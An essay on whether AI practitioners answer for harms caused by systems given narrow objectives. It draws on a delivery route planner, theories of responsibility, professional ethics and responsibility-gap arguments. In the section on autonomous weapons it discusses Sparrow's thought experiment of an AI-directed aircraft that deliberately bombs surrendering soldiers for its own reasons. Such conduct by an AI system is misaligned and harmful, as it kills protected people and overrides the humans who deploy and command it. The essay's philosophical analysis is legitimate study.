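# Are AI practitioners responsible for harms caused by systems they gave only a narrow objective?

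## What it means to optimise without judging, and to wash one's hands

AI practitioners design, train or tune artificial intelligence systems. Much of their work consists of picking one quantity that a computer can measure, such as clicks on a page, errors on a test or kilometres on a delivery round, and building a system to maximise or minimise it. That quantity usually leaves out some things that matter morally. People disagree about whether practitioners are responsible when such a system does harm that they never aimed at and may never have thought about. Some hold that practitioners owe others only skilled and honest work. Others think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what such systems do, and others again that whoever sets a machine a goal must answer for what happens when the machine pursues it.

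Operational researchers, who apply mathematics to decisions about transport, production and staffing, have had this dispute since the 1960s, as Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) recount in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*. They see no reason to treat large language models differently from older decision software on this point, since any kind of algorithm can have unintended effects.

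### Objectives, optimisers and a route planner

A system's objective, which the practitioner picks, is a function that assigns a number to each choice open to the system. An optimiser is a procedure that searches those choices for one with the best number. In machine learning, the choices are settings of the many numerical values inside a model, and training is the search.

Suppose a courier firm, the client, orders a program from a software company, the developer, to plan its drivers' rounds. A practitioner at the software company writes the objective as total distance, D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, where d₁ is the length of the first driver's round and so on, and the program outputs the plan with the smallest D it can find. When the firm uses the planner, total kilometres fall, but the drivers lose their breaks and work longer days, which nobody at either company wanted.

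Gonçalves, Cruz and Attux built a delivery planner with Señoritas Courier, a bicycle delivery cooperative of cis women and trans people in São Paulo, and describe it in *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (2026). The planner uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts from a set of candidate plans, each of which assigns every address to a rider. It works out a short route for each rider and ranks the plans by total distance. It keeps the best plan, combines it with another, occasionally moves an address to a different rider at random, and ranks again. In the first version only total distance affected the ranking, so a plan that exhausted one rider ranked above a slightly longer plan that didn't.

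Trials with the cooperative's own orders produced such plans, with uneven workloads, loads too heavy or bulky to carry, and rounds longer than the riders could or would cycle in a day. The researchers then ran the distance-only version 1,000 times on one real job, with two riders and nine addresses, and 41.2% of the runs broke at least one of the riders' limits. After they added penalties for broken limits and unequal rounds, no run broke a limit, and the average total distance rose by about 17%, from 62.10 to 72.72 km. One small job is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but it is enough to show that a distance objective can produce unworkable days without any bug in the code.

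Breaks disappear for a slightly different reason. A person who plans rounds by hand also tries to keep them short, but she cannot compare all the possibilities, so some slack remains for drivers to use. Software removes it. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that the better an algorithm does on one criterion, the more it removes time that looks unproductive but that workers use to recover or consult one another. Minimising distance can also lengthen the working day, because the shortest route may run through slow streets and distance does not account for unloading time.

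In interviews reported in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), one Chinese food deliverer complained that a route planner "only considers distance," though another said that the suggested route usually kept them within the time limit. Platforms' rules for assigning orders also neglect riders. In *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, Weng and Yu (2021) observe that these rules serve mainly to please customers or to get by with fewer riders, and they connect this with wasted hours and risky driving.

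Total distance is a narrow objective, meaning that it omits morally important things the system's choices affect. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the client cares about, which is probably cost. Scoring a plan by distance is different from evaluating it morally, which means judging whether the plan's results are acceptable.

### How the moral question goes unasked

Practitioners can leave out that judgement for different reasons. Sometimes they don't think of the harm. Bellenguez and colleagues blame this partly on professional habit. An analyst who has spent years on shortest-route problems will tend to hear a request for the "best" routes as a request for the shortest ones, and the model will rarely include where a driver would like to stop for lunch. They ask whether the client in such a case demanded a punishing schedule or whether the choice of objective produced it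 without anyone noticing. They also cite an older example from Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research. Analysts had optimised a scheme that rewarded workers with money, only because they had not thought of any other kind of reward. The workers rejected it, but a scheme that rewarded them with free time satisfied everyone.

In other cases the practitioner does think of the harm but assumes it is someone else's responsibility. She thinks of the drivers' breaks and assumes that the courier firm's transport manager will protect them, while he assumes that a professional planning tool already allows for them. Passing the moral evaluation to another person is a hand-off, and this one fails because nobody takes the evaluation on. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, dividing the work between analysts and decision-makers regularly leaves an area that nobody owns, with each side convinced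 it belongs to the other. The practitioner's assumption is not necessarily foolish, since the manager knows the drivers and the awkward exceptions far better than she does.

A practitioner may also know about the harm and regard it as her concern, but leave it out because she cannot put a number on it. Fatigue and isolation are hard to quantify, and a driver's sense of unfair treatment is harder still. Some of this difficulty can be overcome with effort, however. Gonçalves and colleagues gave each rider their own limits on weight, volume and distance, and used how much distance varied from rider to rider as a proxy for fairness, which made sense because the cooperative pays by distance.

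All three practitioners could deliver identical programs, but their excuses would differ. Only the one who never thought of breaks can offer that as an excuse. The one who left breaks to the manager relied on a belief about what he would do, and that belief may have been reasonable or careless. The one who left out fatigue because she had no way to measure it knew the score was incomplete when she handed over the program.

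### What "responsible" can mean

Whether any of these practitioners is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems.

The most general sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues count a person as a cause of an event if their action was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for it. The practitioner's choice of objective passes this test for the lost breaks. So, very likely, do the firm's decision to buy the planner and the manager's decision to send out its plans unchanged. Many people can therefore be causes of the same harm, and being a cause settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone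 who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect, where it may be wrong to blame her.

Next is answerability, which means that it is right to ask a person to explain and justify what happened. In an example from Duff (2009), *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, I drive into your parked car. You should not blame me at once, but you may expect an explanation and criticise me if I shrug and walk off. I might have swerved to avoid a child, which would justify what I did, or my steering might have failed despite careful maintenance, which would excuse me. Both replies avert blame but concede that I must explain the damage. If I said that someone else was driving, I would be denying that I have anything to answer for. Duff adds that in moral life people must answer even for harm they cause by faultless accident. They also owe that answer to somebody, and Coeckelbergh (2019),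 in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, insists that the people affected by an automated decision, who in the routing case are the drivers, are entitled to demand reasons for it.

Philosophers usually hold that a person who causes harm deserves blame only if she meets two further conditions, both of which Coeckelbergh traces to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the action originate in her and that she act voluntarily. The knowledge condition requires that she know what she is doing. If a running child knocks me into a vase in your hall, I lack control. If you have just put the vase behind a door, where I could not have expected it, I lack knowledge. In either case I broke the vase but am not to blame.

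Writers differ over how much the knowledge condition demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it morally significant, its consequences, and her alternatives. The practitioner may therefore need to be aware that she is fixing how the firm ranks its rounds, that drivers' rest is at stake, that this rest will shrink, and that another objective was available. Many writers accept that it is enough if she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and most deny that ignorance excuses when it results from an earlier blameworthy failure. Porter and colleagues add that someone who had control and could have foreseen the result deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another.

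Liability means having to bear the cost of a harm, and it doesn't always require blame. A negligence claim depends on fault. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the scope of the duty. But under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit. If a courier firm's overtired driver negligently runs into a cyclist, the firm may owe compensation even though its managers did nothing wrong. Strict product liability can also make a producer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness. Whether an AI practitioner's company is liable therefore doesn't settle whether she deserves blame.

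Besides being responsible for harm already done, a person can have forward-looking duties, which are the things her role requires her to do. Porter and colleagues say that such duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with her other duties. For instance, a manager should not give an engineer a deadline that she can meet only by neglecting safety. Forward-looking duties matter a good deal in computing because designers are often far removed from the effects of their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) remarks that the designers of an automated decision system settle in advance how it will decide and rarely see how it affects people, sometimes years later. A practitioner might be blameless for the breaks that drivers lost in the first month and still have a duty to change the planner once their complaints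 reach her.

### Pilate and the elders

To wash one's hands of something is to declare that one is not responsible for it. The expression comes from the Gospel of Matthew, and the gesture appears earlier in Deuteronomy.

In Matthew 27, the Roman governor Pontius Pilate asks a crowd what evil his prisoner Jesus has done, and they only shout louder for his crucifixion. Pilate sees that he is getting nowhere and that a riot is starting, so he washes his hands in front of them, declares himself innocent of Jesus's blood and tells them to see to it themselves (verse 24). He then has Jesus flogged and hands him over to be crucified (verse 26).

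Deuteronomy 21:1–9 sets out what to do when a murder victim is found in open country and nobody knows who the killer is. Elders and judges measure the distance to the surrounding towns. The elders of the nearest town then take a heifer that has never pulled in a yoke to a valley with running water, where no one has ploughed or sown, and break its neck. They wash their hands over it and declare that their hands did not shed this blood and their eyes did not see it done. They ask God not to hold the death against the people.

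The gesture is the same in both passages, so whether the disclaimer is true depends on the facts behind it. The elders' two statements closely match the two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. They say that their hands did not do it, so the killing was not under their control, and that their eyes did not see it, so they did not know of it. Both statements are true. Pilate could truthfully make neither, because he had the power to release the prisoner, saw no crime in him, and still ordered the execution. The riot that was beginning might reduce his blame, but it made refusal harder, not impossible, and he claimed to be innocent rather than merely under pressure. He may have sincerely disliked the outcome, but that does not make him innocent either.

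The passages also differ over answerability. The town measured as nearest to the body must answer for the death, though the measurement does not make it guilty. Its elders come forward even though they are innocent, perform the task the law gives them and offer an answer that clears them. Pilate tries to avoid answering. He tells the crowd to see to it, as if the judgement were now theirs, but still carries out the act himself. Someone in his position today could point to a piece of software instead of a crowd, which philosophers call agency laundering.

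The practitioner who built the route planner resembles both the elders and Pilate, but her case differs from theirs. Like the elders, she was not there when a driver skipped lunch for the fifth day in a row, and she may not have known about it. Like Pilate, she made a choice that the result depended on, and she could have chosen differently. But they each faced a single death, whereas she set a rule in advance for thousands of working days she would never see. If she wrote the objective and never looked at what it would do to the drivers, can she truthfully say, as the elders did, that her hands did not do this and her eyes did not see it?

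## The view that practitioners answer only for skill and honesty

On this view, a practitioner who builds a system to find short delivery rounds for a courier firm is responsible only for doing the work competently and telling the firm the truth about what she built. The firm is responsible for judging whether the rounds are acceptable, and it must obey employment law, which voters can change if they dislike the results. People who hold this view can accept that morals have a place in technical work. They think moral questions get better answers when one person writes the objective and someone else judges the results.

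Professional rules for engineers also tend to support this view. In an ethics ruling, Case 61-10, the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States considered engineers whose employer had assigned them to design a product of lower quality. It ruled that they should not question the company's business decision, but that they had to point out any safety hazards and could give management their opinions. *Creating a New Moral Imagination for Engineering*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes engineering codes for being far clearer about lawbreaking, false data and deception than about the purpose of engineering or the work engineers should refuse. It argues that this lets engineers disclaim responsibility for how others use their inventions. A defender of the codes could answer that engineers agree on what false data is but not on what engineering is for,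 so a code can enforce honesty but not a vision of society.

The fuller defence appeals to legitimacy, the special role of professionals, the need for clear goals and scientific objectivity. These arguments all assume that somebody else judges the results, which is less certain for AI systems than for most of the work the arguments were originally about.

### Private values in public systems

If the practitioner believes that parents should be home for dinner and quietly gives drivers with children the shorter rounds, the childless drivers will finish late every evening. Her motive is kind, but she is governing people who did not choose her, never agreed to the change, don't know about it and have no way to appeal.

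The argument from legitimacy generalises from such cases. People disagree about what is fair. When a practitioner writes a value into a system, it binds everyone the system affects, including those who reject it, and they usually cannot see it. Her training in finding short routes does not qualify her to settle these disagreements. She should therefore take those values from people with a right to decide: the client within the limits of the law, and the legislature beyond that.

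The American civil engineer and essayist Samuel Florman defends his profession along these lines in *Quotes from the Works of Samuel C. Florman*. He points out that engineers do not make the laws, have the money or set the fashions, and he says the "technocratic elite" that intellectuals complain of does not exist. His best example is safety. Extra safety features are expensive but not hard to design, and engineers would have an easier time if their fellow citizens declared that safety came first whatever the cost. The citizens have not declared this, so an engineer who builds as though they had is overruling them about how to spend their own money. Florman also thinks that a system that relies on heroism from its technologists can be neither stable nor efficient.

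He only partly supports those who want practitioners to leave the public interest to others, though. He wants young engineers to be idealistic and to "serve the public interest as they see it". He thought the main trouble with engineers had always been a failure to recognise that life is complex, rather than a lack of morality. For a century they had put an unthinking faith in "efficiency" and "progress", and he feared that they would now do the same with "social responsibility", so he advised them to beware of slogans. The same warning applies to a practitioner who minimises kilometres on the assumption that shorter is obviously better, because that is an unthinking faith in efficiency.

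Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, a review of what operational researchers have written about ethics, accept the premise of the legitimacy argument but reject its conclusion. They agree that professionals should not tell others what is good for them, but they distinguish a person's idea of a good life from whether an arrangement is acceptable to everyone concerned. They think a professional can reason about fairness without imposing a way of life. Their test is whether she could justify the choice from the position of everyone who may have to live with it. A rule that every driver gets time for lunch passes easily, while the rule that favours parents would have trouble because the childless drivers have an obvious complaint. The legitimacy argument is therefore a strong objection to imposing contested personal ideals, but a much weaker objection to protections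 that almost anyone in the drivers' place would want.

It also matters who the client is. The drivers did not choose the distance objective either, so leaving out their breaks is at least as much of an imposition as including them. Ormerod and Ulrich recall that critics in the 1970s and 1980s objected that operational research served only the rich and powerful organisations that could afford it. Deferring to the client can mean deferring to whoever had the money to order the system.

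Laws and technical standards often contain values that a public body has already approved, so practitioners do not always have to choose between their own values and none. Van Gorp and Van de Poel's *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design* examines how engineers used such rules in four design projects. Engineers who designed pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants kept to familiar working principles and layouts. They followed European law and the standards behind it, which they believed produced safe installations. The rules still left gaps. Those for an arched bridge in Amsterdam did not cover people climbing its gently sloping arches, so the designers had to decide for themselves whether to prevent it.

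A team at Delft University of Technology had much less to rely on. It was designing a family car that weighed no more than 400 kg, when European family cars weighed about 1,200 kg. A car that light could not do very well in the standard crash tests. The team concluded that those tests encouraged heavy cars that made people feel safe without necessarily protecting them in, say, a collision with a tree, so it rejected the tests and worked from its own norms. One was that the driver should feel a little vulnerable, because team members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in something like a Citroën 2CV. The designers based this decision about other people's safety directly on their personal experience.

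AI practitioners can defer to existing rules in some cases but not in others. Software that plans lorry drivers' work can take its limits from working-time law, and the practitioner who writes those limits in is not imposing personal values. The law on chatbots that lonely people confide in is recent and leaves a great deal open, so on many questions their builders have no decision by a legislature or standards body to defer to.

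### The lawyer's exemption

In 1871 the English judge Bramwell remarked that a client is entitled to tell his barrister, "I want your advocacy, not your judgment. I prefer that of the Court." Murray Schwartz, an American law professor, stated the idea as two principles in 1978. Under his principle of professionalism, an advocate must, within the rules of the profession, maximise the likelihood that her client wins. Under his principle of nonaccountability, an advocate who does this is not legally, professionally or morally accountable for the means she uses or the ends she achieves. Under the two principles together, the advocate has a narrow objective, the probability of winning, and may leave the moral evaluation to others.

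The way courts work helps explain this permission. Each side has its own advocate, and an impartial judge or jury decides after hearing both. If advocates judged their own clients first, unpopular people would lose before they reached the courtroom. The advocate also deceives no one when she argues for a claim she privately doubts, since everybody present knows that she is arguing a case and not giving her opinion. A politician who votes for a measure she disapproves of has no such defence.

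AI practitioners could make a similar case. Few organisations can build the most capable systems, and if their staff refused every lawful client they disliked, those staff would be deciding who may use an important technology. A tobacco wholesaler needs its deliveries planned like any other business, and someone who disapproves of tobacco can still think a practitioner should plan them.

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, has made the best-known criticism of nonaccountability. He argues that the lawyer's excuse rests on a duty that comes with her role, and that the role exists because the adversary system needs it, so the excuse is only as strong as the justification for that system. Luban thinks the system is very good at protecting a person whom the state is prosecuting, and that work for people without power has an especially strong moral foundation. He sees a much weaker case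 for the system in a civil dispute between a large company and an injured customer. There it may be no worse than the alternatives, which is reason enough to keep it but not to excuse a lawyer who helps to inflict a serious wrong. She has to weigh her duty to the client against the harm and answer for the result.

A book excerpt in *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, argues that the principle of nonaccountability is wrong and that people should stop using it to think about lawyers' ethics. Schwartz himself applied the principle only to advocates, and thought that lawyers who negotiate or advise should be accountable. McMorrow and Scheuer's *The Moral Responsibility of the Corporate Lawyer* likewise argues that theories of nonaccountability are particularly weak for transactional lawyers, who arrange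 deals rather than argue cases.

The practitioner's position is closer to the deal-maker's than to the advocate's. The courier firm has a planner, but the drivers have no planner designed to shorten their days, and no judge weighs the two sides before the vans leave. An advocate's speech has no effect until a court accepts it, whereas the planner's output sets the drivers' working day as soon as the manager presses a button. The practitioner is more like an advocate if the manager reviews each plan and hears the drivers' objections, because the manager then does something like the court's job.

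### One objective or none

The argument from clarity comes from the theory of the firm. Jensen (2001) argues in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so an organisation needs a single-valued objective to act purposefully. A manager whose board tells her to maximise both this year's profit and market share may be able to raise both for a while. Eventually, a price cut would win customers but reduce profit, and she has no instruction for choosing between them.

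Jensen, a financial economist, was arguing against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and neighbours. He thought this made managers less accountable, because a manager who must serve everybody can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gained from it. He wanted managers to maximise the firm's total market value instead. He read two hundred years of economics as implying that social welfare is greatest when every firm does this, provided there are no monopolies or externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Where those exist, he assigned the problem to government, which sets the rules under which firms compete.

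The logical part of this argument applies to an optimiser even more strictly than to a firm. A sensible manager can handle two conflicting goals without an exact rule, but a search procedure that must return one best plan needs a way to rank every pair of plans. Suppose the route planner finds one plan that covers 200 km but makes the drivers lose four breaks, and another that covers 220 km with no lost breaks. An instruction to minimise both kilometres and lost breaks does not favour either plan. Once the practitioner decides that a lost break counts as much as w extra kilometres, the scores are 200 + 4w and 220, and the second plan has the lower, better score whenever w is greater than 5.

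The example also shows a limit of the argument, because an objective must be single to be usable but need not be narrow. The combined score is a single number, so it meets Jensen's requirement, yet it includes the breaks. She could also minimise distance among only those plans that lose no breaks, which again leaves one quantity to minimise. Gonçalves and colleagues broadened their delivery planner's objective in a similar way by adding penalties.

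Some software avoids choosing w by returning every plan that no other plan beats on every count, which here means both plans. This postpones the choice until a person looks at the list, so it helps only if somebody does.

The remaining argument for narrow objectives is Jensen's point about accountability. Anyone with a map can check whether the planner shortened the rounds. If the objective has a dozen weighted terms, the developer can always excuse a bad result on one by pointing to a good result on another, as can a manager who serves everybody. Simple objectives avoid this problem, but the firm could keep that advantage under a broader objective by measuring distance and breaks separately afterwards.

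Rogge uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to criticise the economic half of the theory. A culmination outcome is only the end state, while a comprehensive outcome includes how people reached it. Value maximisation aims at a single culmination score, but Rogge argues that business decision-makers do not choose that way, and that the stakeholder approach describes their decisions better. For the courier firm, two weeks with equal kilometres have the same culmination outcome even if the drivers agreed to their rounds in one week and learned of them from an app in the other. An optimiser given only the total will treat the weeks as equal, even if the people in charge of it would not.

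### Ethics outside, within and beyond the model

Somebody has to choose w, and that choice raises operational researchers' argument from objectivity. *Ethics outside, within, or beyond OR models?* (Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove, 2002) describes three ways to combine ethics with an optimising model in operational research (OR).

The most respectable form of this view is the traditional one, which keeps ethics outside the model. The analyst looks for a solution that is optimal regardless of what anyone wants, as a physicist looks for a law of nature, and this independence gives the result its scientific authority. If she mixed in her own values, a client who disagreed with them would have no reason to accept her answer. She still has a moral duty to be honest, represent reality as faithfully as she can, use accurate data, and make clear to the user what the model can and cannot do. Le Menestrel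 and Van Wassenhove object that human values, unlike physical laws, change and differ from place to place, and that they influence real decisions. A method borrowed from physics leaves these values out, and an analyst who answers every ethical question by citing her objectivity will appear to be denying responsibility.

One remedy is to put ethics within the model, as the combined score for kilometres and breaks does. Jean-Pierre Brans, an operational researcher, proposed that a group of independent experts set separate ethical weights to represent society's values. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove ask who would choose the experts, how they would agree, and whether any group could measure ethical values well enough to turn them into numbers.

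They also warn that weights make it easier to justify a decision already made. If the transport manager has settled on the 200 km plan, he can say that a lost break counts as 4 km, and the model will recommend that plan. If he prefers the other plan, he can say 6 km. Neither figure looks absurd, and an outsider who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell that he chose the weight to fit the plan. The decision then looks scientific and ethical, which is worse than using an openly narrow objective that nobody could mistake for a moral judgement.

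This is the best reason I know of in the literature on optimisation for keeping ethics out of an objective, and it applies fully to machine learning. Practitioners routinely adjust the weights in an objective, train the system, look at how it behaves and adjust again. Someone who does this in good faith, because early versions treated people badly, follows the same steps as someone looking for weights that excuse what the company already wanted. A developer could reduce the suspicion of manipulation by recording its reasons for each change and publishing the results under several different weights. Leaving the breaks out of the objective prevents anyone from manipulating their weight, but it does so by setting that weight to zero.

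They prefer ethics beyond the model, in which the analyst keeps the model as objective as possible and treats the discussion around it as part of her method. In their example, a business must choose between sources of energy. The analyst calculates the cost of each option and shows a group of experts her model, its assumptions and its known limits. She does not ask them for weights. The experts may point out that nobody can calculate the full environmental consequences of some option and advise more research before anyone acts. They then rank the options from best to worst for the environment. If the cheapest option also ranks first, the business should take it. If the cheapest ranks second, behind the next cheapest, no formula resolves the conflict, and the decision-maker has to choose and bear responsibility for the choice.

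Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove keep a division of labour but ask more of the analyst than honest calculation. She knows from experience what she left out when she built the model, so they want her to take the lead in making it explicit. Brocklesby (2009), in *Ethics beyond the model*, doubts that good intentions are enough for this. He reviewed a major consulting assignment he had led, and argues that the social dynamics around a project can easily override the intentions of the people in it. In extreme cases, they may not fully recognise that this has happened until afterwards.

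Automation also makes discussion harder, because a panel can discuss one choice of energy source but not every delivery round or every reply from a chatbot. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022) connects the growing concern about ethics in operational research with the spread of autonomous systems that use the field's methods to make decisions. Drivers and managers would have to hold the discussion earlier, when they could examine the objective and a sample of the rounds it produces, and repeat it when conditions changed.

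### When nobody evaluates the results

Practitioners could once assume fairly safely that someone else had approved the goal. Operational research grew out of the Second World War, when its scientists worked for governments and most of them shared the aim of winning. According to Ormerod and Ulrich, the scientists kept assuming that society supported their aims when they moved into industry and civil government, although the wartime agreement had gone. C. West Churchman, one of the field's founders, argued early on that they should examine purposes and consequences as well as means, but he persuaded few of his American colleagues at the time.

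Suppose the courier firm's manager looks only at the fuel bill, the drivers are self-employed and have no legal right to breaks, and the practitioner knows all this. The legitimacy argument still counts against setting the drivers' hours by her personal ideals, and it gives her a reason to ask the firm, and the drivers if she can reach them, before she sets the objective. But it gives her no reason to leave the drivers' breaks out, because nobody with a better right to decide has chosen to leave them out.

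The lawyers' argument loses more of its force when there is no court. Bramwell's client preferred the court's judgement to his barrister's, but a client who has no court and declines the practitioner's judgement is asking for no judgement at all. The practitioner may still have good reason to serve an unpopular client, since the argument about access to technology does not depend on a judge. But she has no special exemption from responsibility for how she serves him.

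Jensen's logic still holds, because an optimiser needs a single ranking whether or not anyone is watching. But when tired drivers run into cyclists, the cyclists are harmed by a transaction they had no part in, and his claim about social welfare holds only if government or someone else deals with such harms. Florman (2007), in *Facing Facts about the Engineering Profession*, gives an example of a company waiting for government guidance. When asked about moving jobs abroad, the chairman of Intel cited his legal duty to shareholders, said that he also felt a responsibility to the country, and added that he was looking for public policy "to help guide us". Florman replies that there was no such policy and no sign of one coming. The chairman could sincerely want somebody to consider the employees' interests and still act as if those interests did not matter.

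The duty of honesty is the most defensible part of this view, and it is more demanding than a practitioner might expect. An honest modeller must make clear to users what her model cannot do. She must therefore tell the firm's manager that the planner ignores breaks, in words he will understand and not in an appendix he will never open. If he replies that breaks are not his concern either, she has fully met that duty, but she also knows that the firm will use the rounds without anyone having judged whether they leave enough time for breaks.

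## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

Some AI systems go on learning from the people who use them, so a practitioner may do skilled work, tell the client everything she knows, and still be unable to say what her system will do next month. If it then harms someone, she can say that she neither controlled nor predicted what it did. The client, who understands the system less than she does, can say the same, and it makes little sense to blame a machine. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

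The philosophers who first argued for responsibility gaps wanted to protect people from unfair blame, but they also thought that a society has a serious problem if nobody is responsible for what machines do.

### How programmers lose control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form. He begins with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from a manual how a device will behave in normal use, and because she can predict this, she is responsible for what she does with it. If the device behaves in some other way, its manufacturer is responsible. People apply the same rule to candles, which need no manual. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

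Sometimes neither of them had control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss collectively. Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
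2. What a learning system does depends on what it has picked up in training and use, as well as on what its makers wrote.
3. Its makers cannot predict or check all of this. Its users often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. Some harms therefore come from behaviour that no human being sufficiently controlled, and it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

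He adds that giving up these machines is not realistic, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Most of his paper supports the claim about prediction by describing how programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect, explain and correct the program. An expert system draws conclusions from stored rules. Its programmer may not know in what order it will apply them, but she can still read the rules and change a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights. Its trainer cannot read them as she would read rules, so she has to test the network on examples and infer what it has learned.

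A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. In Matthias's examples, it continues to do so after the customer has installed it, so testing it beforehand is of limited use. Even a better programmer would have to permit some mistakes, because the system learns by trial and error.

Matthias's best-known example is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic to keep waiting and travel times short. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually bring the overall waiting time close to the lowest possible. But the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that holding the manufacturer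 responsible for it would be unjust.

The argument fits some current systems better than others. Developers usually keep a large language model's weights fixed between releases, so they can test the version people will use, though not on everything people will ask. A lift or a recommendation system that retrains itself every night is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

### A weapon that picks its own targets

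Three years later, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same for that reason would face a war crimes charge.

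Sparrow considers who could be put on trial when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets. He would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that this might happen, the people who sent the weapon into battle accepted that risk. He also compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

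The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon does, the more the officer would be taking the blame for decisions she did not make. Sparrow argues that we cannot punish the machine either, unless it can suffer in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

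Matthias thinks we cannot do without learning machines and must live with the gap in responsibility until our morality and laws are adapted to them. Sparrow, however, thinks armies must not use such machines as weapons at all. He argues that a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, because we owe this to the people we kill and to their relatives, who are entitled to know who was responsible and why. It follows from his argument that an officer who deploys such a weapon, knowing that nobody could be responsible for its killings, has done wrong and is answerable for deploying it.

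A system's degree of autonomy also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without human help, whereas philosophers usually mean that someone acts on her own thoughts and motives. Sparrow's argument requires something close to the philosophers' meaning. He concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may hold and the officer may remain responsible. An unsupervised route planner is at most unpredictable. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), thinks the argument fails even for weapons, because a commander can control whether a weapon does harm simply by being in command of it.

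### Other things that can go missing

Blame is only one of the things that people want when a machine harms them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
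| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the person it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decision to citizens | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers and managers look only at a system's technical benefits |

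Matthias and Sparrow were writing about a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that even this gap predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms for which no individual was to blame. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a case without AI, in which a ship takes an approved but riskier route after routine, rather sloppy maintenance. Faults in the vessel and mistakes by its trained crew combine to sink it, and crew members die. Several people did slightly worse than they should have, but on traditional accounts their combined responsibility falls far short of the size of the loss.

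The other three gaps do less to excuse the practitioner. A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with software still owes her patient an explanation, and her inability to give one is a reason to complain about the software. The gap in active responsibility is no excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their bad effects is not her job. Her upbringing and her firm's culture may explain this belief, but she still has a duty to reduce those effects.

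Their discussion of public bodies also complicates Matthias's account of lost control. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the people who translate the law into software and analyse the data. A programmer may therefore know less than the old case officer did about why a particular family lost its benefits, but have far more influence over how many families lose them.

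### Replies to the argument

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept them calmly and those who find them alarming. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is one of the doubters. Danaher (2022) summarises part of Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. On this argument, if we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human being, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame, so there is still no gap when nobody does.

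This view is an effective reply to anyone who insists that every harm must have a culprit. It is less comforting to the people harmed, who may want the harm repaired and a promise that it will not happen again, even if they don't want anyone blamed.

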